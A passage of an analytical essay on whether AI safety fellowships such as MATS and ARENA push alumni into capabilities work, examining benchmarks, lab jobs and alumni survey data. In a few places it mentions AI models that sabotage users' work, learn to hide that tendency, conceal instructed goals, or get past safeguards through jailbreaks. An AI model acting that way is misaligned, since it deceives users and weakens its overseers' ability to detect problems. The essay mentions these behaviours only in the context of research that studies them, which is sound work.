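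Evaluation work can also advance capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which ARENA now teaches, also requires tasks and a way to score them, so a developer can train on a published benchmark or use it as a pattern for writing thousands of similar tasks. Even a developer that never trains on the benchmark can use its score as a target and to see which changes to a model helped. One stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026* builds realistic benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity. Realism makes the tasks better for testing models but also for training them, and a model that learns to find flaws in order to repair them gains a skill that is also useful for attacks.

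ARENA's staff had a similar worry in 2023, but there are decent replies to it. Frontier labs can write or buy far more tasks than a fellow can produce in ten weeks, so one more set may make little difference. Evaluators can keep the tasks private and publish only the scores, although this makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the test is any good. And some tests measure things no customer wants, such as a tendency to sabotage the user's work, so a developer who trains against them may make the model safer, or may teach it to hide the tendency.

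It is not always obvious in advance which tests those are. The ERA project on secret-keeping looks for models that conceal a goal placed in their instructions. A safety researcher would see a high score as a warning, but a company whose chatbot has confidential instructions from a business customer might be pleased with it. Another ERA fellow, in technical governance, is studying whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to spread training across many sites. Both regulators who hope to spot large training runs and developers without a huge data center need to know the answer.

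From these cases, I can only guess at a ranking. I think policy work has the least spillover, most evaluation work has more, and work on elicitation and capability benchmarks has not much less than ordinary machine learning engineering.

### Oversight and the supply of engineers

The case for moving people into these roles is that governments and outside evaluators need capable staff of their own to check AI companies. A frontier lab that misses out on one good candidate has plenty of others, while a public agency may not. If the 2024 commenter was right about that, a fellow adds more at a public agency than on a lab's safety team.

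Nanda disagreed in the same discussion, though he admitted that he was obviously biased as a Google DeepMind employee. He argued that some alignment research needs direct access to the most advanced models, and that it is very important for whoever builds the most powerful AI to have an excellent alignment team. His argument has some merit, because testing can expose a model that deceives its users and a law can forbid its release, but someone still has to work out how to build one that doesn't. However, companies may not adopt a safety method that makes a product slower or more expensive until a regulator requires it or an embarrassing test result pushes them to.

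How much technical work a program gives up by offering governance places depends on who fills them. A prosecutor who joins ERA would not otherwise have taken up interpretability. In winter 2024–25, MATS aimed for 80 fellows and got 77, so its eight governance fellows probably displaced few engineers. Places were scarcer in summer 2026, when MATS had a long waitlist.

The conflict is sharpest in technical governance, which needs people who could do either job. One fellow in ERA's technical governance group is a computer architect who worked on energy-efficient design for smart glasses at Meta and later helped develop interpretability methods. If a fellowship draws someone with those skills away from designing faster AI hardware, it prevents some capabilities work and gives regulators an expert they would struggle to hire. If that person would otherwise have stayed in interpretability, the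 fellowship takes an engineer from technical safety research without preventing any capabilities work.

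## Placement, frontier labs and the gap between jobs

In 2023 a critic of ARENA described how a well-meaning graduate could end up doing capabilities work. Someone learns machine learning engineering to work on safety, then finds that safety jobs are scarce, insecure and lower paid. The same skills qualify them for engineering jobs on capabilities teams, so they reluctantly apply for those. The critic thought ARENA had chosen its participants well. Screening applicants for motivation does little about this problem, because the graduate still wants to work on safety but has trouble finding a suitable job.

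McDougall replied by listing what the five full-time participants in ARENA's first round had gone on to do. The list included internships at an academic safety center, a work trial at Leap Labs, places at MATS, independent research on a grant, and an interpretability job at EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab. None of the positions was a capabilities job, but most were temporary, which supports the critic's point about the market. McDougall expected the shortage of opportunities to ease over the years.

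Finding a job in AI safety has become easier for some people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, was doubling. He also said that many people who retrain still can't get hired. Safety teams have money and vacancies, but some of their managers already supervise 10 to 20 people, so the teams want recruits who can soon lead others.

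### References, career fairs and guest speakers

According to Kidd, people need finished research and references from researchers whom employers trust to get hired, and a MATS fellow can leave with both. A mentor can recommend a fellow to safety teams and decline to recommend them to a product team. But the fellow can list the research and the program on their résumé when applying for any job.

Programs also choose which employers to invite. In 2026, ARENA's career talks came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Neither sells a frontier model, so participants who follow up on these talks will probably be applying for safety work. But leaving frontier labs off the schedule doesn't stop them from contacting the program. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had approached ARENA after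 its 2023 round.

A member of the MATS team cautioned against reading too much into fellows' preference for frontier labs in the program's winter 2023–24 career-fair survey. Most of these fellows were working on problems for which a lab had one of the world's leading teams. They generally thought well of careers at government institutes and evaluation organizations, but preferred to continue their own research. A commenter replied that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it has a lot of influence over what fellows want. That seems right, so the choice of mentors probably steers careers more than a career fair does.

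A Microsoft employee was sorry to see the company missing from the survey. The employee thought MATS fellows would be excellent hires for an alignment team, but Microsoft didn't have one. Inviting a company without an alignment team would mostly introduce fellows to other kinds of work.

### Bridging money and the MATS extension

The most direct way to ease job-market pressure is to give graduates money to live on while they finish research or look for a safety job. MATS's extension combines this with continued mentoring and support. In 2024 it ran from April to July, and fellows generally had to find their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Fifty people applied and MATS accepted 36. Many fellows said they used the extension to turn early experiments into something they could show others, and about three quarters published a paper, a blog post or some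 code.

About five months after the extension, 61% of the fellows who answered MATS's follow-up were working full-time on AI safety, and 22% were doing some safety-related work. The remaining 17% had not found a job.

These results can't show what the extension caused. Only 18 of the 36 fellows answered, so the percentages represent 11, 4 and 3 people. The share of all 36 fellows working full-time on safety would be 31% if none of the other 18 were doing so, and 81% if all of them were. MATS had also selected these fellows for their mentors' endorsements, good research plans and success in raising money, all of which would have helped them stay in safety without the extension. MATS could learn more by following the 14 applicants it turned down, especially those who only just missed out, though the comparison would be imperfect because some of them may have found grants elsewhere.

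The jobs counted in the 61% were often temporary. A third of respondents were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD, while only one person (6%) worked at a technical safety organization. Most of the fellows had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and did. One person did join a lab in a technical role outside safety. This looks like the outcome the critic of ARENA feared, although MATS doesn't report whether that person had wanted a safety job or would have joined the lab without MATS.

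Before leaving, fellows had told MATS that their options included technical roles in capabilities and general engineering. Most worried that safety jobs were scarce and highly competitive, and about requirements such as three to five years of engineering experience. Some outside the United States also had visa problems, which a grant doesn't solve. MATS concluded that it should offer more career coaching, help fellows make backup plans and identify earlier which fellows are at risk of unemployment.

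A grant limits spillover most when the recipient would otherwise take a capabilities job. If the alternative is a PhD in interpretability or ordinary software work at a bank, the grant may still pay for useful research but prevents no capabilities work. A grant can also just delay the choice, since a fellow who still lacks what employers want after six months will face it again. Grants also depend on funders, whose plans may change. EA Funds, for example, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund that will focus mainly on technical safety and governance.

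### Safety jobs at frontier labs

A graduate can end the gap between jobs by joining a frontier lab's safety team, which pays well. The most disputed question about placement is probably whether such a job reduces risk.

The argument against such jobs is that they help the company build and sell its models. Kidd, who has spent years sending people into safety research, told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared safety research to steering a plane. Passengers get on board once they trust the plane to land where they want, which gives its makers a reason to build a faster engine. He gave RLHF as an example but was undecided about whether developing it had been a mistake.

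This argument can hold even if everyone acts in good faith. A lab needs models that follow instructions and don't embarrass its customers, so it has a commercial reason to pay for some safety research even if its managers don't care about extinction. A respected safety team may also help it recruit people and reassure legislators. If so, a talented hire who cares deeply about AI risk could be more useful to the company than a mediocre hire who is unconcerned about it.

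The best argument for placing safety researchers at frontier labs is that they have to study the most capable models and get their methods built into them. How much access they need depends on the research. Kidd thinks people can do excellent interpretability work on openly available models, because these are now about as capable as the previous generation of frontier models. But to learn how to supervise models stronger than their supervisors, researchers need results from newer models, which may show new kinds of bad behavior. Nanda also argued for access, and added that a lab's alignment team is an especially good place for early-career researchers to learn engineering.

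One project from Anthropic's fellowship shows how hard it is to settle the dispute. Anthropic credits a fellow with a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. It calls the method a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the protections it uses for models that could help people build especially dangerous weapons. Someone outside the company could have developed the method but might have struggled to get it adopted. Yet safeguards also make it easier for a company to release a powerful model. The fellow's work made the public safer if Anthropic would otherwise have released its models with weaker protection, but if Anthropic would have waited, the work also brought the release forward.

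The need for access to internal models is a weaker argument for Anthropic's fellowship, because the fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces. They could do much of this research elsewhere with the same mentors and computing budget. A permanent safety job is easier to justify when it involves internal models or lets the researcher change how the company trains and releases them.

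### What 80,000 Hours recommends

The 80,000 Hours job board, where ARENA also advertises, has become more cautious about the labs. In early 2024 a staff member still defended listing some roles outside safety, because working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers. The nonprofit's earlier advice had praised leading labs as places to gain skills, contacts and a good reputation.

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours updated its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) after the previous year's events made the organization more concerned about such jobs. The review still says that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens inside the companies, and its overall verdict is "it's complicated". By that summer, the only OpenAI roles on the organization's job board were in information security and direct safety work.

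*80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argues that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruitment. It also favors not advertising jobs at Anthropic, though less confidently. In the discussion that followed, a critic asked how to tell a useful safety job from one with a misleading label. The job board's staff did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be outright lies, but accepted that one team's safety work might blend into product work. The staff can read a job description before listing a role, but they have little way of checking what the person hired does a year later.

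The 80,000 Hours job board still lists jobs at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *Anthropic* page lists 38 safety, policy and security roles, and warns that the frontier companies are "gambling with our future". It advises readers to take a safety role at one of these companies only if they have a confident case for its impact compared with their other options, and have discussed that case with other people. The *OpenAI* page lists 30 such roles, although the board recommends almost no jobs there.

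The advice to consult someone else about these advertised jobs is sensible, because people tend to find good reasons for accepting an offer they already want. Many MATS fellows would naturally ask their mentor, who may work at the lab making the offer. A program could arrange for someone outside the labs to go through offers with fellows, which would take a few hours of an adviser's time.

Some people in AI safety reject lab jobs altogether. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that 80,000 Hours picked out jobs at these companies, including some that looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety, and that its job board didn't warn applicants about OpenAI's past behavior. The essay is probably by Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. It is one person's argument, and the camp doesn't appear to have published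 a rule against lab jobs.

### Anthropic as trainer and employer

Anthropic can hire the fellows it trains. It first announced its fellowship as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on AI safety research. For the fellowships starting in May and July 2026, it looked for people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI and interested in a full-time job at the company.

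Anthropic advertised a broader next round, with five workstreams for fellows starting in late September 2026, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems. Reinforcement learning fellows might build training environments for safety-related tasks, or environments that improve Claude's capabilities in the fellow's own field. Anthropic calls some of the projects "capabilities-focused". It also changed the motivation it asked for to making sure AI is safe and beneficial for society as a whole, which a product engineer could sincerely claim.

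Anthropic asked candidates for their preferences but would consider each of them for all five workstreams by default, so someone who applied because of the safety research could be offered capabilities work. Anthropic said it was working to separate the applications. *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, WFH.team's copy of the advertisement for January 2027, covers only the two engineering workstreams.

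Students may still encounter the five tracks as a single program. USC Viterbi's careers notice *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) listed them together, with an interest in Anthropic's mission of reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI as a requirement.

Anthropic has published several figures on hiring, which measure slightly different things.

| Fellowship page | What Anthropic reports about earlier fellows |
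|---|---|
| Safety fellowship, May and July 2026 | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Reinforcement learning fellowship, September 2026 | 25–50% received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort |
| Current page for the safety fellowship | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

If the 35% applied to all of the program's 200 or more fellows, at least 70 would have become safety hires. That is a far better record of getting people into frontier labs than the 2024 MATS extension had, and many of these fellows had no gap between jobs. But we can't tell from these figures how many safety fellows took other jobs at Anthropic, because the 35% covers only people who joined to work on safety, while the offers may have come from any team.

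A nonprofit like MATS would count it as something of a failure if a safety fellow joined a capabilities team, but Anthropic would still have made a successful hire. The company may sincerely want its safety teams to grow, but it has less reason than an outside funder to discourage people from joining its other teams.

### Moves after hiring

Even a carefully placed researcher may later move from safety to capabilities work. Managers can reassign people as priorities change, and someone who joined to study oversight may find reinforcement learning more interesting. Anthropic tells applicants that it works as "a single cohesive team" on a few large research efforts, which probably makes it easier for staff to move between the two kinds of work.

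If 5% of alumni in lab safety jobs moved to capabilities work each year and nobody moved back, 14% would have moved after three years, or about ten of 70. No one has published the real rate, and people do move the other way. One MATS alumnus joined a lab's capabilities team and transferred to safety projects as soon as they could. Safety researchers can also change companies. Jan Leike led a large alignment effort at OpenAI before he left for Anthropic.

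Programs can prepare fellows for the possibility that a lab job will change after they take it, but they have no say in whether it does. MATS planned a workshop on safety culture at labs for summer 2024 because its staff took seriously the worry that young researchers might change their values after joining a lab, or find it hard to raise the alarm. The workshop might help a fellow notice that their job has gradually turned into product work, but to leave they would still need another job or enough savings to go without one.

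### Founders

Some alumni avoid the shortage of jobs by starting an organization. For example, one fellow from the 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research. New organizations can also create jobs for other graduates.

In 2023 MATS worried that the public and new funders might be misled by projects that called themselves AI safety but only made AI easier to sell, and it said that empowering the founders of such projects was not one of its goals. It expected to be able to be a little less cautious once the field had grown. For autumn 2026 MATS opened a founding and field-building track, and it now describes its work as training "researchers and founders". This doesn't necessarily contradict its earlier position, since MATS had objected only to misleading projects, but its announcement of the track doesn't explain how it will identify them.

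Money was the main obstacle in 2024. A commenter suggested that $300,000 would pay three people and their computing costs for about nine months, or roughly $11,000 per person per month. A member of the MATS team thought this reasonable, if a little low, but knew many alumni who had struggled to raise money for new projects. Nanda doubted that inexperienced researchers should start organizations, because most would do better to learn in a job first.

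By Kidd's account, funding has since become easier to find. He told The Cognitive Revolution that there were about a dozen venture capital firms focused on AI safety. These firms presumably want a return, so the companies they back need customers, and frontier labs are among the most likely buyers of safety tools. A start-up that builds training environments for safety tasks could build them for coding or finance with much the same staff. A founder who still cares about AI risk could become a capabilities supplier by accepting a large order in a bad year.

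Before admitting a founder, a program could ask who would pay for the product and what the company would do if only the commercial half of it sold. The answers matter more than they would for an ordinary fellow because founders decide what their employees work on, and a single successful company can have more effect than the careers of many other alumni, as Habryka's examples from the early labs suggest.

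### Pledges and conditions on later work

A program could ask fellows to promise not to do capabilities work for, say, three years. The public descriptions of MATS, ARENA and Anthropic's fellowship include no such pledge. Anthropic would find it hard to justify one, since its own fellowship offers capabilities projects.

A binding promise would be hard to enforce. MATS runs mainly in Berkeley, and California law voids most contracts that stop people from practicing a lawful profession. English courts can enforce such restrictions, but only if they are reasonable and protect the other party's legitimate interest, which a charity that teaches programming might struggle to prove. The contract would also have to define capabilities work. Researchers can't agree whether RLHF counts, and a court would probably find it just as hard to decide. And few nonprofits would want to spend donors' money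 suing a former student.

A voluntary pledge would avoid the legal trouble and might strengthen the resolve of people who take promises seriously, though they are the least likely to need it. Applicants who want the fellowship for their career would sign too, and some would later decide that their new job counted as safety. A strict pledge could even do harm if it kept a conscientious graduate off a capabilities team from which they might later have moved to safety work, as the MATS alumnus did.

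Conditions on money are more practical, because a funder can stop paying without going to court. The 2024 extension already worked a little like this, since fellows needed a research plan and a grant to continue. A funder could also hold back part of its support and pay it as a bonus for each year an alumnus spends in safety work, which would narrow the pay gap when people choose a job. This would cost more than a pledge, and some of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. The bonus would help most with nonprofit and government jobs. It would be small next to a frontier lab's salary, so the funder might reasonably exclude lab jobs, which would also avoid arguments over which of them count as safety work.

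## Tracking what alumni do

A program can learn what its alumni do by asking them or by looking them up. This won't change anyone's career, but without it the program can't tell whether its interviews, curriculum or choice of mentors kept anyone out of capabilities work. For example, MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares cohorts that MATS chose under different selection systems, but only by mentors' ratings and publications. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts. One of those systems could have let in twice as many future capabilities researchers as another, and MATS couldn't tell from this comparison.

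### The MATS survey of 2024

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two of about 157 alumni (46%) answered. Of those who answered, 49% said they had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. Together, these two groups make up the 78% that MATS reports as working on alignment. One person (1.4%) reported working or interning on AI capabilities.

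MATS first published that last figure as 7%. Its report had listed five alumni in capabilities work, and 5 out of 72 is 6.9%. MATS then realized that two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the program before winter 2023–24. Two of the remaining three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics, which left one person out of 72. Adding the two late answers gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because several other alumni of the same programs also answered in or after September.

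MATS is right that a fair calculation would include those people too. If there were eight of them, for example, the share would be 3 out of 82, or 3.7%. But the corrected figure of 1.4% is still too low as an estimate for the whole group. MATS knew of three people among its roughly 157 early alumni who said they worked on capabilities, which is 1.9% even if none of the others did. Three cases would be 1.4% only if the four programs had about 216 alumni.

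MATS also published the three people's own descriptions of their work. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, and another worked on "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining is the stage in which a company trains a model on an enormous body of text, and it produces much of the model's general ability. The first job is plainly capabilities work, and the second is at least partly so. The third person was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First, which may not be capabilities work at all. MATS doesn't specify which of the three answered in time, so the single case behind the 1.4% could be any of them.

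A reader asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs in any role. MATS replied that people on the labs' safety teams had generally ticked the alignment category, and some had also ticked capabilities. So the 78% includes an unknown number of people at frontier labs, whom a critic of lab safety jobs would classify differently. MATS added that it was tracing where every alumnus had ended up, since most of this information is public, and would share the results separately.

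### The alumni who did not answer

Even if the 72 respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 72 would run from almost zero to about 7.5%. That range doesn't account for the possibility that people in capabilities jobs were less willing to fill in a form from a safety program. If 10% of the 85 non-respondents did capabilities work, the share for all early alumni would be about 6%. If 20% did, it would be about 11.5%.

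There is weak evidence that non-respondents were more likely to work on capabilities. One of the 72 people who answered on time reported capabilities work, as did at least two of those who answered late, a group that seems to have been small. If ten people answered late, the rate among them was at least 20%. People who take months to answer a survey are probably more like those who never answer than prompt respondents are. However, the two late respondents who reported capabilities work may have changed jobs between the spring and September, and two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

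Someone from MATS has since given a much higher rate. In an online discussion, a commenter defending the program estimated from the 1.4% in capabilities and the 49% in alignment jobs that three alumni worked in capabilities for every hundred in safety. The person from MATS, citing the program's long-term career data, put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs at eight to one, which is 12 or 13 in capabilities for every hundred in safety. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it had trained 446 fellows and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If the eight-to-one ratio applies to the same alumni, about 10% of them, or some 45 people, were in capabilities jobs.

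The 10% figure is about seven times the survey's 1.4%. Non-response could explain the gap among early alumni if about 17% of non-respondents had gone into capabilities work. Later cohorts may also have gone to frontier labs more often, and early alumni have had more time to move. MATS may be stricter when it classifies jobs itself. The comment included no definitions or head counts, so 10% is rough. It is still probably a better estimate than 1.4%, because someone at MATS had little reason to exaggerate it.

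How much 10% matters depends on a judgment that no survey can settle. In the same comment, the person from MATS guessed that one new median safety researcher makes up for about 100 new median capabilities researchers, though 10 wouldn't be a crazy figure either. In 2023, MATS had estimated 5 to 10. By any of these estimates, eight safety jobs for every capabilities job is an excellent result. Someone who shares Habryka's view of the labs would rather know what each of the 45 is working on.

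### The survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. MATS gives no response rate, but perhaps three in ten replied, given how many fellows it had trained by then. The analysis by cohort uses 106 of the replies. Of these, 33 came from people whose most recent cohort was summer 2025. They were still in the program or had only just left, so their answers are of little use for judging where alumni end up.

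The "frontier lab" column in the results by cohort does not show the share of alumni employed at frontier labs. The employer categories overlap heavily. Of the 18 people on the 2025 extension, 94% are counted under AI safety organizations and 100% under frontier labs. The column may include fellows whose mentors work at a lab, but this is a guess.

The commentary on the survey also doesn't match the survey's numbers. It puts the share of respondents at AI safety organizations at 50% to 80% or more, but the table shows 83% to 100%. It also reports that alumni mostly credited MATS with connections and a stronger résumé, but the most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions). A stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21) came next, and together these three outnumber skills. The order hardly matters for spillover, since a frontier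 lab's capabilities team would welcome any of the four.

MATS warns that the survey respondents skew heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. Publication rates are one way to test this, because MATS has them for most members of each cohort, whether or not they responded. The table combines each main program with its extension and converts MATS's percentages to approximate head counts.

| Cohort | Survey respondents who had published | Alumni on record who had published |
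|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| Summer 2024 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| Summer 2025 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |

In the two middle cohorts, respondents had published about as often as everyone else, but the ten respondents from winter 2023–24 look like a select group. The difference for summer 2025 is probably due to timing, since the respondents answered in 2025 and MATS compiled the records in 2026. MATS also counted blank survey answers as a "no", which would lower the respondents' rate a little.

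So the survey may be less skewed toward successful alumni than MATS fears, at least when success is measured by publications. This is only mildly reassuring about capabilities work, because someone who published two good papers at MATS and then joined a pretraining team counts as successful by this measure but may still prefer not to tell MATS about the new job.

### Looking people up

Outsiders can track alumni through public profiles, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos Network, Tarbell, Apart Labs, IAPS and PIBBS. He estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. When asked about frontier labs, he said 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at one outside explicit safety teams.

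Clay cautions that he made these estimates quickly, with some help from AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. Some readers were surprised that the 80% was so high. The figure may be high partly because he included current participants, who are in the field by definition. It may also be high because 11% of the people went on to another fellowship, which keeps someone in AI safety for a few months but doesn't show that anyone will hire them.

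The 4.5% could overstate or understate the share of alumni who do capabilities work. It leaves out people who build AI products at companies other than frontier labs, and it may include lawyers or policy staff at the labs. It is also an average across very different programs. Several of the nine fellowships train people for policy or journalism, few of whom could join a pretraining team. If all 30 had come from MATS, which supplied 218 of the profiles, the rate for MATS would be about 14%. The 10% implied by the eight-to-one ratio lies between these two figures, so the two sources are at least compatible.

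The LinkedIn data is also incomplete, because Clay could find only people who mention the fellowship on their profiles. For MATS, that was about half of the fellows it had trained. It is hard to guess which way this biases the count. Someone at a frontier lab has good reason to list a prestigious fellowship, while an independent researcher may not use LinkedIn at all.

Clay's list also shows that more than one program could easily take credit for the same person. Over a fifth of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship. He found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. ARENA and MATS can both report a success if someone who attended both now works at a safety nonprofit, but if that person works on a capabilities team, both have contributed to the spillover, and adding their separate counts would count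 the person twice. The nine fellowships Clay set out to trace don't include SPAR, ARENA, LASR Labs or AI Safety Camp, so he has no comparable estimates for them.

BlueDot Impact, which runs the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, searched online for all 342 people it had admitted to its 2022 alignment course and sent them a survey in January 2024. It estimates that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when admitted, and that 123 were about two years later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said they wanted a career in safety. The other 20 had different career plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

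The course is most likely to have changed the careers of those 20 people. BlueDot could identify them only because it had recorded everyone's plans beforehand, which takes almost no effort. But a plan from January 2022 is weak evidence of what someone would have done without the course, because ChatGPT came out that November and many people who had never considered working in AI did so afterwards. BlueDot's results also don't include a count of people doing capabilities work. When BlueDot checked, 219 people were not working on safety, and the same online searches would have shown that some were teachers or bankers and others were training models.

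### ARENA's prediction

ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, made a prediction in 2023 that someone could check in the same way. A critic had told him that what graduates do in the first year after a course is weak evidence of what job they will have in two or three years. McDougall accepted that it would take time to get this information. He wrote that he would change his view if check-ins a year later showed that a nontrivial fraction of graduates from ARENA's first two rounds, or from MLAB, were working in capabilities, but that this did not seem at all likely.

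That year ended in 2024, but ARENA's report on its January 2026 round gives no result for the earlier graduates. All 29 participants in the January round answered surveys before the first day and on the last day, which was too early to know what jobs they would get. Four were then in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and another 24 were applying for such jobs or planning to. Checking a year or two later how many of these 28 had found such a job would be a fair test of whether participants who want to work on safety get the chance.

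ARENA does stay in touch with some graduates. In February 2026, during the last week of that round, it arranged one-to-one conversations between participants and alumni who now work in AI safety. Such meetings help participants, but they may give staff too favorable an impression of what alumni do, since ARENA doesn't invite those who went to product teams. ARENA says it has judged itself by the same four criteria since at least its fourth round. The last is to speed up participants' move into AI safety, and end-of-course surveys can't establish whether participants have made that move.

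It would be easy to find out what participants went on to do but hard to judge whether McDougall's prediction was right, because he never defined "nontrivial fraction". The first round also had only five full-time participants, so one person in a capabilities job would make up 20% of them. ARENA could avoid this problem for its recent rounds by setting a threshold in advance, such as 10% of participants in capabilities jobs after three years, and publishing the result either way.

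### Comparing fellows with people on the waitlist

None of these counts measures the net effect, because none includes similar people who did not take part. It is easier to ask alumni what they would have done otherwise, but people are not very good at judging that. In 2024, MATS asked whether the program had made any of their outcomes worse. One person would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether that was a good thing. A former machine learning engineer thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, so in that case the program may have reduced the skill available for capabilities work.

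MATS could do better by also tracking the people it almost admitted and comparing them with those it offered places. For summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waitlist, and each of the 189 was wanted by at least one stream. These two groups are far more alike than fellows and the other 2,000 applicants are. MATS would record both groups now and look everyone up later, writing only to those whose jobs remained unclear. It would keep everyone in their original group, including people later admitted from the waitlist, because moving them would bring back the selection that the comparison is meant to avoid.

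Tracing people is manageable, since Clay built a database of over 600 during a summer project. Privacy needs some thought. Clay shares his data only case by case because it contains personal information, and rejected applicants have less reason than fellows to expect MATS to be reading their profiles in 2029. MATS could warn future applicants with a sentence on the application form and write to current ones.

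Classifying the jobs is harder. One respondent in 2024 was about to join an alignment team at Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff". That title alone doesn't show whether someone does safety research or trains the next model, so reviewers would need papers, personal websites or a reply from the person. They would also need written rules for mixed jobs like "alignment and pretraining". A colleague should first remove every mention of MATS from the job histories, because reviewers who know that someone was a fellow may be quicker to classify an ambiguous role as safety work. Two reviewers should classify each job separately, and MATS should publish how often they disagreed. It could then report the result twice, counting unclear jobs once as safety and once as capabilities.

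It seems reasonable to wait about three years before assessing what alumni do, because many fellows are still students when they finish and others live on short grants. Early publication rates can be misleading. MATS found that 94% of alumni from the summer 2024 extension had published something, but only 14% of those from the cohort that had finished most recently. MATS attributes much of this difference to time. Alumni also move between teams, so it would be worth checking their jobs once a year and comparing cohorts at the same length of time after the program.

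Mentors would still have preferred the fellows to the waitlisted applicants, so if fellows later did less capabilities work, that might be because mentors had picked the more committed people. MATS could reduce this problem by comparing only the last person each stream admitted with the first one it put on the waitlist, but the sample would be much smaller. Better still, when a mentor can't decide between two applicants for a final place, MATS could draw lots. Any later difference between winners and losers would then come from the program or from chance.

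Many applicants who didn't get a place at MATS would join another fellowship. The comparison would therefore measure how much MATS adds over an applicant's next-best option, which is what someone deciding whether to fund MATS needs to know. It would understate the programs' combined effect, since a person who misses MATS and joins ERA instead has still done a safety fellowship.

### How many people the study would need

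Capabilities jobs are rare enough among alumni that the study would need a great many people. Suppose that 6% of one group and 3% of the other end up in capabilities work, so that the program either halves the rate or doubles it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Rates of 3% and 6% give 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0009, or about 750 people per group.

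MATS waitlists 63 people per round, so it would need twelve rounds to collect 750 of them. Because it admits twice as many people as it waitlists, eight to ten rounds would be enough, but it would then have to wait three years to follow up on the last one. By then, frontier labs may want different skills from the ones MATS teaches now. With the summer 2026 round alone, MATS could reliably detect only a huge difference, such as 3% of fellows against about 17% of the waitlist.

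Several programs could reach 750 sooner by pooling their data, if they agreed on what counts as a capabilities job and kept records of applicants they narrowly rejected. But pooling would mix courses with fellowships and policy tracks with engineering. If ARENA lowered the rate at which people took capabilities jobs and another program raised it, the average might show no effect.

A single MATS cohort could still show fairly well whether the fellowship has much influence on careers. If 75% of fellows and 54% of waitlisted applicants were working in AI safety three years later, a sample of 126 fellows and 63 waitlisted applicants would be just about large enough to detect the gap. That would not settle the spillover question, because the waitlisted applicants outside safety might be teaching physics or working at a bank. But if both groups were equally likely to work in safety, it would be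 difficult to believe that the program was diverting many people from capabilities work.

MATS could learn more about the few alumni in capabilities jobs by talking to them than from statistics. There are roughly 45, so it could try to speak to all of them and ask whether they had a capabilities offer before the program, who recommended them, and whether they had looked for a safety job first. If someone turned down two safety offers to join a pretraining team, that would suggest a weakness in the motivation screen. The job market would be a more likely explanation for someone who applied to twenty safety organizations and heard nothing back. MATS could also compare the answers of winter 2023–24 fellows with what they wrote at the start of the program about what they would be doing without it.

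## What funders ask for and what they can check

MATS could follow up its waitlisted applicants on its own initiative, but the study would take three years and might produce an unflattering result. MATS is more likely to do it if a funder asks, and only a few funders are large enough that a program would feel obliged to agree. *Find funding fast* describes a new public directory of AI safety projects, whose organizers say that a few large funds distribute most of the field's money privately.

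### Who pays for MATS

The largest of these funds is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* records $2,381,609 in May 2024 for MATS's summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, which went to AI Safety Support, the organization that had been paying the fellows' stipends. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records another $3,382,029 a month later for the same two cohorts, paid to MATS itself. The two grants total about $5.8 million, and Open Philanthropy later added $2,321,550 for the winter cohort's research expenses.

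MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the cash gifts it has received directly since it became an independent charity. The table adds them up by donor.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
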